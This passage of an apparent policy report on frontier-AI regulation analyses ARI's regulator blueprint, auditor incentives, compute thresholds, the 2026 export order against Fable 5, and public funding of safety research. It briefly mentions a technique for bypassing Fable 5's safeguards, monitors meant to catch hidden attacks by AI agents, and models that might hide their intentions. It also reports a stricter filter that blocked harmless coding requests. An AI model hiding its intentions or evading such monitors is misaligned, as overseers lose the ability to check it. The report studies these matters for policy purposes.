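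If a developer shows that a stronger precaution works, the regulator may require it of all developers in the next cycle. A company that has already paid for the precaution may welcome this because its rivals will have to pay too, but the possibility also gives companies that fear the expense a reason not to try it.

ARI worries that automated AI research could advance faster than the regulator can update its standards. Developers would therefore file confidential quarterly reports on this research and report any major change within four business days. The quarterly reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of its output that humans check.

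### Government examiners and private auditors

At first, government staff would do all the checking. One group would test models, and another would continuously examine developers' safety practices, as the Federal Reserve examines the largest American banks. Model tests can reveal that a developer ignored a dangerous result, and examiners can find out if it never ran the test. Incident reports and whistleblowers could prompt extra examinations.

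ARI would bring in private auditors only if enough good ones exist:

| Phase | Who checks compliance in each risk domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government |
| 2 | The government and an accredited auditor chosen by the developer |
| 3 | One accredited auditor chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government |

In phase 3, the government would still do some of the examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could check the auditors' work. It would never delegate adequacy assurance, because judging whether a framework is good enough helps it decide what the next standards should require.

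ARI expects the government to have the expertise for this work but perhaps not enough staff. Five developers with five risk domains each would need 25 compliance examinations per cycle, or 50 in the later phases, when two examiners cover each domain.

### Paying auditors to look for violations

An auditor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying the auditor a bounty for each violation it finds can fail to solve this problem.

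They add private regulators to Han and colleagues' model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. Each regulator decides whether to buy good inspection tools, which cost 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time; without them, it catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to take precautions. A company that is caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

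The government offers a regulator 1.2 units per company. Under the bounty scheme, the regulator gets the money only for catching an unsafe company, while under what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", it gets the money unless it misses an unsafe company. The table gives the regulator's profit.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
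|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. When a regulator buys good tools, companies take precautions, so it finds no violations and earns nothing. It then stops paying for the tools, and the companies go back to skipping precautions. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a regulator with good tools still finds no violations. Vigilant incentives reward the regulator for deterring violations, so many regulators in the model buy the tools. But once companies are always safe, a regulator earns more without the tools, so some become complacent and stop buying them, and unsafe behaviour can return.

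The model assumes that the government always discovers a missed violation. Suppose instead that the government repeats only one audit in four, though it always recognises careless work when it does, and that a careful audit costs $2 million more than a careless one. An auditor would then save money by being careless unless it lost more than $8 million when caught, which may be more than its whole fee. Penalties therefore have to include lost accreditation or legal liability. ARI would let the government withdraw accreditation, and would reduce auditors' protection from lawsuits once they did most of the checking. It would also pass fees through a government fund, which could hold back part of each payment until the repeat audits were finished.

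Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government that inspects companies itself and catches the same share of violations. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that going faster would be better for society. Private regulators make this mistake less often because they stop investing when they cannot deter anyone. Excessive caution is a smaller worry for bioweapons or loss of control, which would mostly harm outsiders, so in the model government examiners are the better choice for these risks, provided they are as good as private ones.

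### Cost, capture and mistaken standards

ARI's blueprint gives no budget. If each of the 25 examinations took ten specialists a full year, at $300,000 per specialist, the total would be $75 million. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so developers could easily pay for the examinations.

Delays could cost much more. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. Each month of delay to a new model that would increase Anthropic's revenue by a tenth would cost the company more than $500 million. The law should therefore set a deadline for the regulator's decision and let the developer appeal.

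A large fixed cost could also protect the biggest companies from competition. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be a fifth of the training budget of a developer just above ARI's spending threshold, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue. Free government test suites and fees based on revenue would reduce the burden on smaller developers. Leading developers might also persuade the regulator to adopt standards that they already met and their rivals did not. To limit this risk, ARI would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decision to the regulator.

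Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular danger when most of the experts work for those companies. ARI would rotate examiners, restrict moves between examiners and developers, and limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. Politicians can also capture an agency, and these rules would do little to prevent that.

A minimum standard that cannot be lowered could also make a mistake hard to correct. In June, Anthropic trained a stricter filter for Fable 5 to satisfy the government, and it blocked more harmless coding requests as well as dangerous ones. If a regulator had made that filter the minimum, Anthropic could have loosened it only by showing that the margin of safety was unchanged, which would be hard to show for rare but severe harms. ARI would let the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress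 renewed it, but nine years is a long time to keep a bad standard. Standards that specify a result, such as the share of known attacks a model must resist, would at least let developers replace a poor method without waiting for a new rule.

### When weak standards make AI less safe

A standard can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. For many AI products, a creator trains a general-purpose model and an adapter turns it into something like a medical screening tool. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for adapters alone can make the final product less safe.

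In the simplest version of their model, the creator brings the product to safety level b0, and the adapter raises it to b1. Safer products earn more money, which the two companies share:

creator's profit = δ · r · b1 − c0 · b0²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ) · r · b1 − c1 · (b1 − b0)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the creator's share of that revenue, and c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is. Costs grow with the square of the amount of safety work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The table gives the results when the companies split revenue equally and r, c0 and c1 all equal 1.

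| Rule | Creator's safety work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and adapter must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the adapter must bring the total to 0.49, the creator can stop its own safety work and leave it all to the adapter. The adapter does just enough to comply, so the product ends up slightly less safe than before. In this example, a minimum just above 0.375 cuts safety by almost a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, because it requires more than the companies would have provided without a rule.

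Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the adapter backfires. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance. Rules for both companies can make both better off, since each knows the other will do its part.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, and a weak rule could not make things worse. That assumption may be less accurate for severe risks, which fall mostly on people who never buy the product. The model also assumes that an adapter can make up for whatever the creator leaves out, but a company that only rents access to an AI model may be unable to fix dangerous abilities in the AI model's weights. This is another reason to put the main duties on creators. GSA's AI clause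 does nearly the opposite, since it mostly binds companies that handle government data.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

ARI's August blueprint uses a compute threshold, which its May proposal had avoided, but requires the regulator to review it on a fixed cycle.

A simple formula shows how quickly such a threshold can age. If the computing power needed for an ability halves every h years, then after t years a developer needs

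C(t) = C(0) · 2^(−t/h)

Suppose h is one year and a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. In three years it will take 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold, and a developer will be able to build a model with that ability without being covered. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). The small model may then have abilities that we would not expect from its own training computation.

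ARI wants to keep coverage "focused on the frontier itself", which would often mean raising the threshold as ordinary models grow. But a dangerous model is still dangerous after a rival builds a stronger one, and lowering the threshold to keep covering such models would bring in many more developers.

ARI's spending threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $11,250 a year, the figure derived earlier from IFP's estimate for Nvidia's H100. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $90 million, close to ARI's $100 million threshold. If computing became half as expensive, a developer could train two such models a year and still spend less than the threshold. ARI's test would not cover that developer, because it requires both conditions.

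ARI eventually wants to define frontier models by what they can do, but nobody knows that until someone tests them. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need a quick test, and apply the full rules only to those with dangerous abilities.

### The order against Fable 5

Officials can also act against a particular model without any published standard. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

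The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had regularly used such letters for chip exports to China, but never for an order this broad. The department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology.

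These powers probably don't cover a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees its answers but never receives its weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign developers can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities from those answers. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order.

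The order was prompted by the Amazon researchers' way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and then lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after being unavailable for almost three weeks.

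The order was quick, and it led Anthropic to fix the weakness. But it set no requirements for other developers, although Anthropic found that some of their models could write the same attack code. The company argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in saying so, though it also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

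With a published standard, developers could have known how serious a weakness must be before the government acts. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first measure. A regulator could publish the criteria but keep the test questions secret, because publishing them all would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

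No standard can anticipate every danger, so ARI would keep an emergency power to stop development, internal use or release. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

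Anthropic received the Fable 5 letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Under ARI's procedure, the government would have had until Monday evening to go to court. There, it would have had to explain why withdrawing Fable 5 was necessary if weaker models could do the same thing. ARI doesn't specify a deadline for the court's ruling. A legislature would need to set one, because a slow court could otherwise keep a model off the market for months on weak evidence.

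### Who would do the checking

CAISI has some of the US government's best technical experts, but little money or influence. The statement accompanying its 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to $10,000,000", so CAISI could receive less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports $11 million in funding and a request for $28 million in 2027.

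Roll Call (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew an amendment that would have raised the amount to $100 million, according to House Science Committee Republicans.

Even $28 million would pay for little more than a third of the 25 examinations in the earlier estimate, leaving nothing for the agency's other work. CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May, according to the Miami Herald (2026), but testing a model is only part of examining a developer.

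Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Winter and Bullock estimate that it has ten times the funding, which is consistent with Transformer's figure if they compared the British budget with the $10 million appropriation, since both ratios then imply a British budget of roughly $90 million to $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic's documentation for their mid-2026 models lists several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But neither institute can force a developer to fix what it finds. The European Commission has binding powers over developers, so the EU is closer to having the kind of regulator ARI wants.

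More money alone would not make CAISI independent. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision. That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The White House had already removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, has since left too. CyberScoop reported that the head of NIST would also run CAISI for the time being. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

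Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, require the agency to publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and fund it through fees on covered developers. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone. Congress should set the rate in law, so that neither developers nor the White House could threaten to cut the agency's budget over an unwelcome result.

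## Funding safety research

A regulator can only require precautions that somebody has invented, and developers resist the expensive ones. Government funding for safety research can produce new precautions and make existing ones cheaper. McGinnis hoped in 2010 that this would make regulation unnecessary, but cheaper precautions help only if developers use them.

### How research lowers the safety tax

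Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year spends a tenth of it on computing power and monitors all the work. Monitoring prevents accidents that would cost the developer an average of $600 million a year and outsiders $3 billion.

| Monitoring overhead | Yearly cost to the developer | Developer's own gain or loss | Does it monitor by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.36 billion | −$760 million | No |
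| 10% | $680 million | −$80 million | No |
| 5% | $340 million | +$260 million | Yes |

Society gains from monitoring in every row of the table. When monitoring costs 5%, the developer gains too, so no law is needed. At 10%, research has halved the cost, but the developer still refuses to monitor because most of the benefit goes to other people. A law would then be needed, but it would cost the industry half as much as it would have before the research and meet less resistance.

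Competition can make developers unwilling to use safe methods even when the safety tax is small. In Han and colleagues' race model, a dilemma arises when teams skip safety even though they would be better off collectively if they all kept to it. Cutting the tax from 20% to 5% widens the range of disaster risk that produces this dilemma, from 17–72% to 5–68%. The faster team takes the whole prize however small its lead, so a team with a 5% tax loses the race just as one with a 20% tax does. Research would end the dilemma only if it made the safe method as fast as the unsafe one. A lower tax should do more good in practice, since real developers don't compete for a single prize.

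One British programme has already faced the problem of getting developers to use a safety method. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, set out to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against those guarantees. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on this had become less likely to be reached in time. The programme now concentrates on making software and infrastructure harder to attack, which can help even if frontier developers change nothing.

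### What governments are paying for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had outside experts review the full proposals. It funded 60 projects from a £27 million fund, an average of about £450,000 each.

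Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. The national AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia joined too.

AISI also has smaller schemes. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI failures received up to £200,000 each. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers academics and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the bypassing of safeguards.

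ARIA's £59 million programme is larger and runs until the end of 2027. It funds software tools that let AI agents write mathematical proofs about a system, and projects that use these tools. Under the current call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams build security-critical software with proofs that a computer can check, while a separate team tries to break it. They work in eight-week cycles. The first awards were set at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

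The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.34 per pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million.

| Funding | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 20 infrastructure grants | Up to £4 million | $5 million |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $79 million |
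| Extra money for AISI, announced in October 2026 | £120 million | $161 million |
| One philanthropic grant, to the nonprofit Resolution | $160 million | $160 million |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £120 million for research, testing and technical standards. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that one charity, Coefficient Giving, gave almost the same amount to a single new organisation and called the grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety.

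American and Canadian schemes have been modest. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI, with help from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute.

All these sums are small compared with the costs they might reduce. Cutting the monitoring overhead in the earlier example from 20% to 5% would save one developer about $1 billion a year. If the Alignment Project had only a 4% chance of achieving that, one developer's expected savings in a single year would exceed the project's $36 million in funding. But the developer would keep those savings, which is a reason to ask the industry to fund part of the research.

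### Grants, prizes, contracts and public laboratories

A funder can pay for work in advance or for a result afterwards. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) argues that grants work best when society would gain much more from a discovery than the discoverer could earn, and when nobody can specify the solution beforehand. Prizes suit problems that the market neglects but a funder can define precisely, while contracts suit a buyer who knows what to order.

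A good example of a research prize is Netflix's 2006 offer of $1 million for a better way to recommend films. The company supplied the data and a single numerical measure of success, and more than 2,000 teams entered. Nobody could write such a measure for "an aligned superintelligence", but some parts of the problem now have measurable goals. A government could offer £20 million for a monitor that catches 95% of hidden attacks by an AI agent, raises few false alarms and adds no more than 5% to computing costs. The judges would need to keep the test attacks secret, or entrants would build monitors that caught only those attacks.

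With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product that meets a specification. A prize, by contrast, pays for an invention once and leaves developers free to ignore it. An agency that runs thousands of AI agents needs to monitor them anyway, so it could commit to buying a monitor that meets its specification and become the supplier's first large customer. Frontier developers would not have to use the monitor on unreleased models, but they would have a tested product to buy, and regulators would have a realistic estimate of what requiring one would cost.

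Grants remain the better choice for theory and for questions researchers are still formulating. They also let people without savings take part, because the money normally comes before the work. AISI's Challenge Fund reduces this advantage by paying monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers from funding idle projects, but a small nonprofit may be unable to cover salaries while it waits. AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

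Where researchers work affects what they can study. OpenAI says that laboratories like its own are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power. Academics can pursue ideas with no prospect of a product, and they have less reason to hide an awkward result. A public laboratory can have some of both advantages. AISI, for example, has more than 100 technical staff with priority access to leading models. A government can also use such staff to judge companies' frameworks, an in-house skill that a regulator doesn't gain from grants to universities.

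It would be sensible for governments to pay outsiders for theory and independent tests, do some of the testing themselves, and ask companies for access to models instead of giving them money. Company researchers would still do the work that only they can do, but at the company's expense.

### Whether money redirects scientists

A funding programme might change little if it attracts people who were already working on safety. The economist Kyle Myers used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to test whether targeted money changes what scientists work on. Most NIH grants support ideas that scientists propose themselves, but in the competitions he studied, NIH chose a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for it.

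Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compared applicants for NIH grants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because winners may be better scientists. Applicants who won funding published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

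Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. For each competition, he knew the sum on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists enter a distant competition only when it offers much more money, he can use the difference to estimate how reluctant they are to change direction. He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, far more than NIH's common grants provide.

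An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a "qualitatively small" change required four times the usual funds, an extra $1 million a year. Familiarity with a topic mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

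*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research.

The Alignment Project's largest grants were £1 million, about a third of Myers's $4 million, so they are unlikely to draw many established scientists into a distant field. Some of the projects AISI chose avoid this problem by letting researchers keep their methods. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's choices, and their project applies the same economics to controlling AI systems.

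It may also cost less to get AI researchers to change fields than biologists, who depend on specialised equipment and years of laboratory training, so the $4 million figure is not a reliable estimate for computer science. But a funder probably still gets more for its money by recruiting from neighbouring fields, or by supporting doctoral students before they specialise. Myers also says he knows of no grant meant simply to help scientists change their focus. A government could offer one by paying for a year of retraining without expecting any papers.

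The fading effect is a reason to be wary of short programmes. When AISI announced its 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though other academic grants should follow. A researcher deciding whether to move a laboratory into alignment has good reason to wait for steadier funding. The EU could have the same difficulty with Horizon Europe, its main research programme, through which policymakers direct money to chosen topics.

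### Judging results

Safety research funding is best measured by whether developers adopt the methods it produces, whether those methods catch failures that older ones miss, and how much they reduce the cost of precautions. These measures are better than counting papers, which would reward a funder for paying people to write more of them. However, the results take longer to appear, and a funder still has to consider what would have happened without its money.

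Azoulay and Li recommend comparing funded scientists with similar unfunded ones, and they suggest randomised experiments. The 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI rejected are a possible comparison group. They were probably weaker on average than the funded ones, so the cleanest test would be a lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally.

One funding round would include too few projects to settle much. If developers adopted results from 30% of the funded projects and 15% of the rejected ones, which researchers had completed with other money, the difference would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A funder should plan to combine results from several rounds and keep in touch with the people it turned down.

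### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some research presented as safety work mainly tracks general progress in AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks followed it closely. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress. Some risks increased with capability, since more capable models also knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

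Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim for improvements separable from general capability. Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test, and a more capable successor would be expected to score 70 from its greater capability alone. If a new training method brings the successor to 73, only three of the 13 points gained are evidence for the method. A funder can ask every applicant to report how much of a safety improvement exceeds what greater capability would predict.

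The correlations mostly show that some problems will shrink without public money, not that safety research makes models more capable. Stronger evidence for the objection comes from particular inventions. In 2017, researchers interested in safety helped develop a way of training AI from people's judgments of its behaviour, which later helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

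A project in AISI's portfolio carries a similar risk. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model away from bad behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If the change works, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt it, and they may use the savings to train stronger models.

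Defenders of public funding can answer that capability research is so well funded that a little more makes hardly any difference. The Alignment Project's budget is about 0.004% of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. Safety research is a much smaller field, so the same money should advance it proportionally more. This argument is persuasive for routine work but weaker for a rare idea that changes how everyone trains models, because the effect of such an idea has little to do with its cost.

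A funder could treat projects differently based on what they would produce if they succeeded. Better containment and better tests for dangerous abilities mostly help the people trying to control a model, while faster training helps everyone who trains one. A proposal to speed up training should have to show a large safety benefit that a cheaper, less commercial project could not provide, and the funder might ask to review the results before publication.

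### Replacing what companies would have spent

If the government pays for a study first, a developer that would have paid for it no longer needs to, an effect economists call crowding out. If a government spends £10 million on research and companies cut their own spending on the same problems by £6 million, total spending rises by only £4 million, and the government has paid £2.50 for each additional pound of research.

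Evidence from other fields is more encouraging. Azoulay and Li report that more than 40% of NIH grants lead to research cited in a private company's patent, and that each dollar of NIH money produces about two dollars in private-sector benefits. They also cite a study of small companies that applied for US Department of Energy research grants, which found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital.

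But a drug company builds on public research because it can sell the drug, and there is no comparable market for a method that keeps an unreleased model inside its sandbox. The evidence also concerns the private innovation and investment that follow public research, not a company's willingness to keep paying for safety staff. It gives some reason to doubt that public funding completely crowds out private spending, but no estimate of the size of the effect for AI safety.

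Through its Challenge Fund, AISI seeks research that would not otherwise happen. Applicants have an incentive to say that their work qualifies, so a funder should look for independent evidence, such as whether companies publish on the subject or sell products based on it. Government funding will probably displace the least private spending when it supports work that developers would rather not pay for, such as a test that embarrasses the whole industry or a cheap way for outsiders to check a company's claims.

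A public programme can attract private money without increasing total spending on safety research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, for example, could have come from its budget for in-house safety work. A government that wants company donations to add to total spending could match them only if the company also reports its internal safety spending and does not cut it. The definition of safety work that inspectors need for computing subsidies would also be useful for this reporting.

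### Making developers bolder

Better safety methods may encourage developers to take more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory car safety features by driving more dangerously.

Jensen and colleagues' equations show how much of a safety gain a developer could lose this way. The developer in the earlier example uses 100 units of computing power for safety and 400 for performance, has a 90% chance of causing no disaster, and finds safety much harder to achieve as performance rises (θ = 2). Research then doubles the productivity of its safety work.

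| Computing power moved from safety to performance | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| 50 units | 91.9% |
| 66 units | 90.0% |
| 75 units | 88.3% |

If the developer changes nothing else, its odds of avoiding disaster double. If it moves half its safety computing power to performance, it keeps some of the gain. Moving about two-thirds cancels the gain, and moving more leaves the world less safe than it would have been without the research. A developer might move that much if it reasoned that a quarter of its safety computing power now does the same work as before, but forgot that the stronger model it builds with the rest is harder to make safe.

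A developer that finds a way to stay safe with fewer resources might reasonably use some of what it saves to build a better product. But a developer that ignores harm to outsiders will give up more of the safety gain than is best for society. A legal minimum can prevent this if regulators raise it when a better method appears, as ARI's proposed regulator could. A rule fixing the developer's safety computing at 20% of the total would also work in this example, because it would keep the developer in the first row.

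### When AI does the research

Governments designed most research grants to pay people, but AI systems now do part of the work, so computing power makes up a larger share of the cost. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that models have become good enough to make real progress on alignment theory. The nonprofit will spend its money on researchers, AI models that help with the reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

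The balance between money and credits can change quickly from one British programme to the next. The Alignment Project had £27 million in funding and, according to DIGIT, offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The AI Biosecurity Lab that HM Treasury announced in October will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Computing power is easier to redirect to new problems than salaried researchers are. Myers estimates that redirecting an established biologist costs millions of dollars, while a researcher can assign a team of AI agents to a new problem the same afternoon. This could make targeted funding much more effective if enough people know which problems to choose.

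The speed of checking results often limits safety research done with AI agents. Suppose ten researchers can each properly check 20 results a month, and their agents produce 1,000 in total. The team can check only 200, so doubling the computing power adds nothing useful. If software can automatically verify 90% of the results, people need to check only 100, and the same team could handle twice the computing power.

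ARIA's proof-checking tools may matter beyond the software they protect. A program can check a formal proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. People still have to decide whether the theorem describes the right property, and Ammann expects that to become the part that most needs careful human review. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit for machine-learning work, including adapting existing models, but moved the money to these tools after frontier AI advanced faster than expected.

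Automated checking is harder for questions such as whether a model is hiding its intentions. A funder that gave every project the same mix of cash and computing power would waste computing power on these questions and leave theorists with too little of it. More of the budget for such questions should go to people, especially when the AI doing the research might share the fault that the researchers are looking for.

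Credits cost the developer that supplies them less than their face value, and a laboratory that relies on them may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about that developer. Cash lets researchers switch suppliers or use open models. It also protects a funder from guessing wrong about prices, because if the cost of computing halves during a three-year project, unspent cash will buy twice as much.

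Resolution's conditional $52 million suggests a way to handle the uncertainty. A public funder could pay for people at the start and release computing money in stages, once a team has shown that it can check what its AI systems produce. This need not slow funding down, since Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and AISI's timetable for the Challenge Fund allowed eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

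## Estimating how much development will move out of reach

Developers have less reason to avoid safety rules when precautions are less burdensome, but any rule that still imposes a burden may push work to places, companies or activities it doesn't cover. Before adopting a rule, a government needs to estimate how much work will move beyond its reach, and how much can move before the rule does more harm than good.

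### The case that rules backfire

A company that bears the safety tax can lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. The rival may be in another country, may publish its model weights so that anyone can remove the safeguards, or may be a private laboratory that takes no public money and so has no funding condition to meet. If such rivals take the lead, the most advanced models will come from developers who take fewer precautions, even if every developer the law covers obeys it.

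McGinnis feared in 2010 that regulation would strengthen worse governments, because computing is central to military technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares part of this view. In an essay of November 30, 2026, he rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But he also calls for mandatory testing and for blocking dangerous models in the same essay, so he evidently thinks a country can regulate AI without losing to authoritarian states.

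Governments face the same pressure as companies. Jensen and colleagues point out that a country may regulate too little in order to outcompete its rivals.

### What keeps developers in place

Frontier developers need chips, large sites, skilled staff and rich customers, and few places have all four. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the cost of one large Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion so far. Its buildings took about two years on average to go from the first work on the shell to full operation. A developer that wanted to leave a country would have to wait that long for a replacement site or find someone with spare chips to rent.

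Staff are also hard to move. *Regulate or Compete?* (Navigating AI Risks, 2023) quotes Paul Scharre of CNAS as saying that more than half of China's best AI undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and that over 90% of the Chinese students who took doctorates there stayed. Those figures are a few years old, and immigration policy could change them quickly.

Developers' need for customers may do the most to keep them within reach of regulation. A company can move its headquarters in a few months, but moving does not exempt it from a rule that applies to everyone who sells in the market.

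These ties are weaker for some developers than for others. A small team that adapts an open model needs few chips and can work almost anywhere. Even a large company can keep its staff in one country and rent computing power in another, so a country that regulates only data centres will miss some of the work its own citizens direct.

### How much departure is too much

Suppose each unit of AI development carries a risk of 1 before the rules. The rules cut the risk of work that stays to *a*. Work that leaves carries a higher risk, *b*, because the developers most likely to leave are those that dislike precautions, and nobody checks on them afterwards. If a share *x* of the work leaves, then

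total risk = a(1 − x) + bx

The rules make things worse when this exceeds 1, which happens when

x > (1 − a) / (b − a)

If the rules cut risk to 0.7 and departing work carries a risk of 1.5, the break-even share is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. If the rules cut risk only to 0.95, the break-even share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

| Risk of work that stays | Break-even if departing work carries 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
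|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 55% | 37.5% | 23% | 13% |
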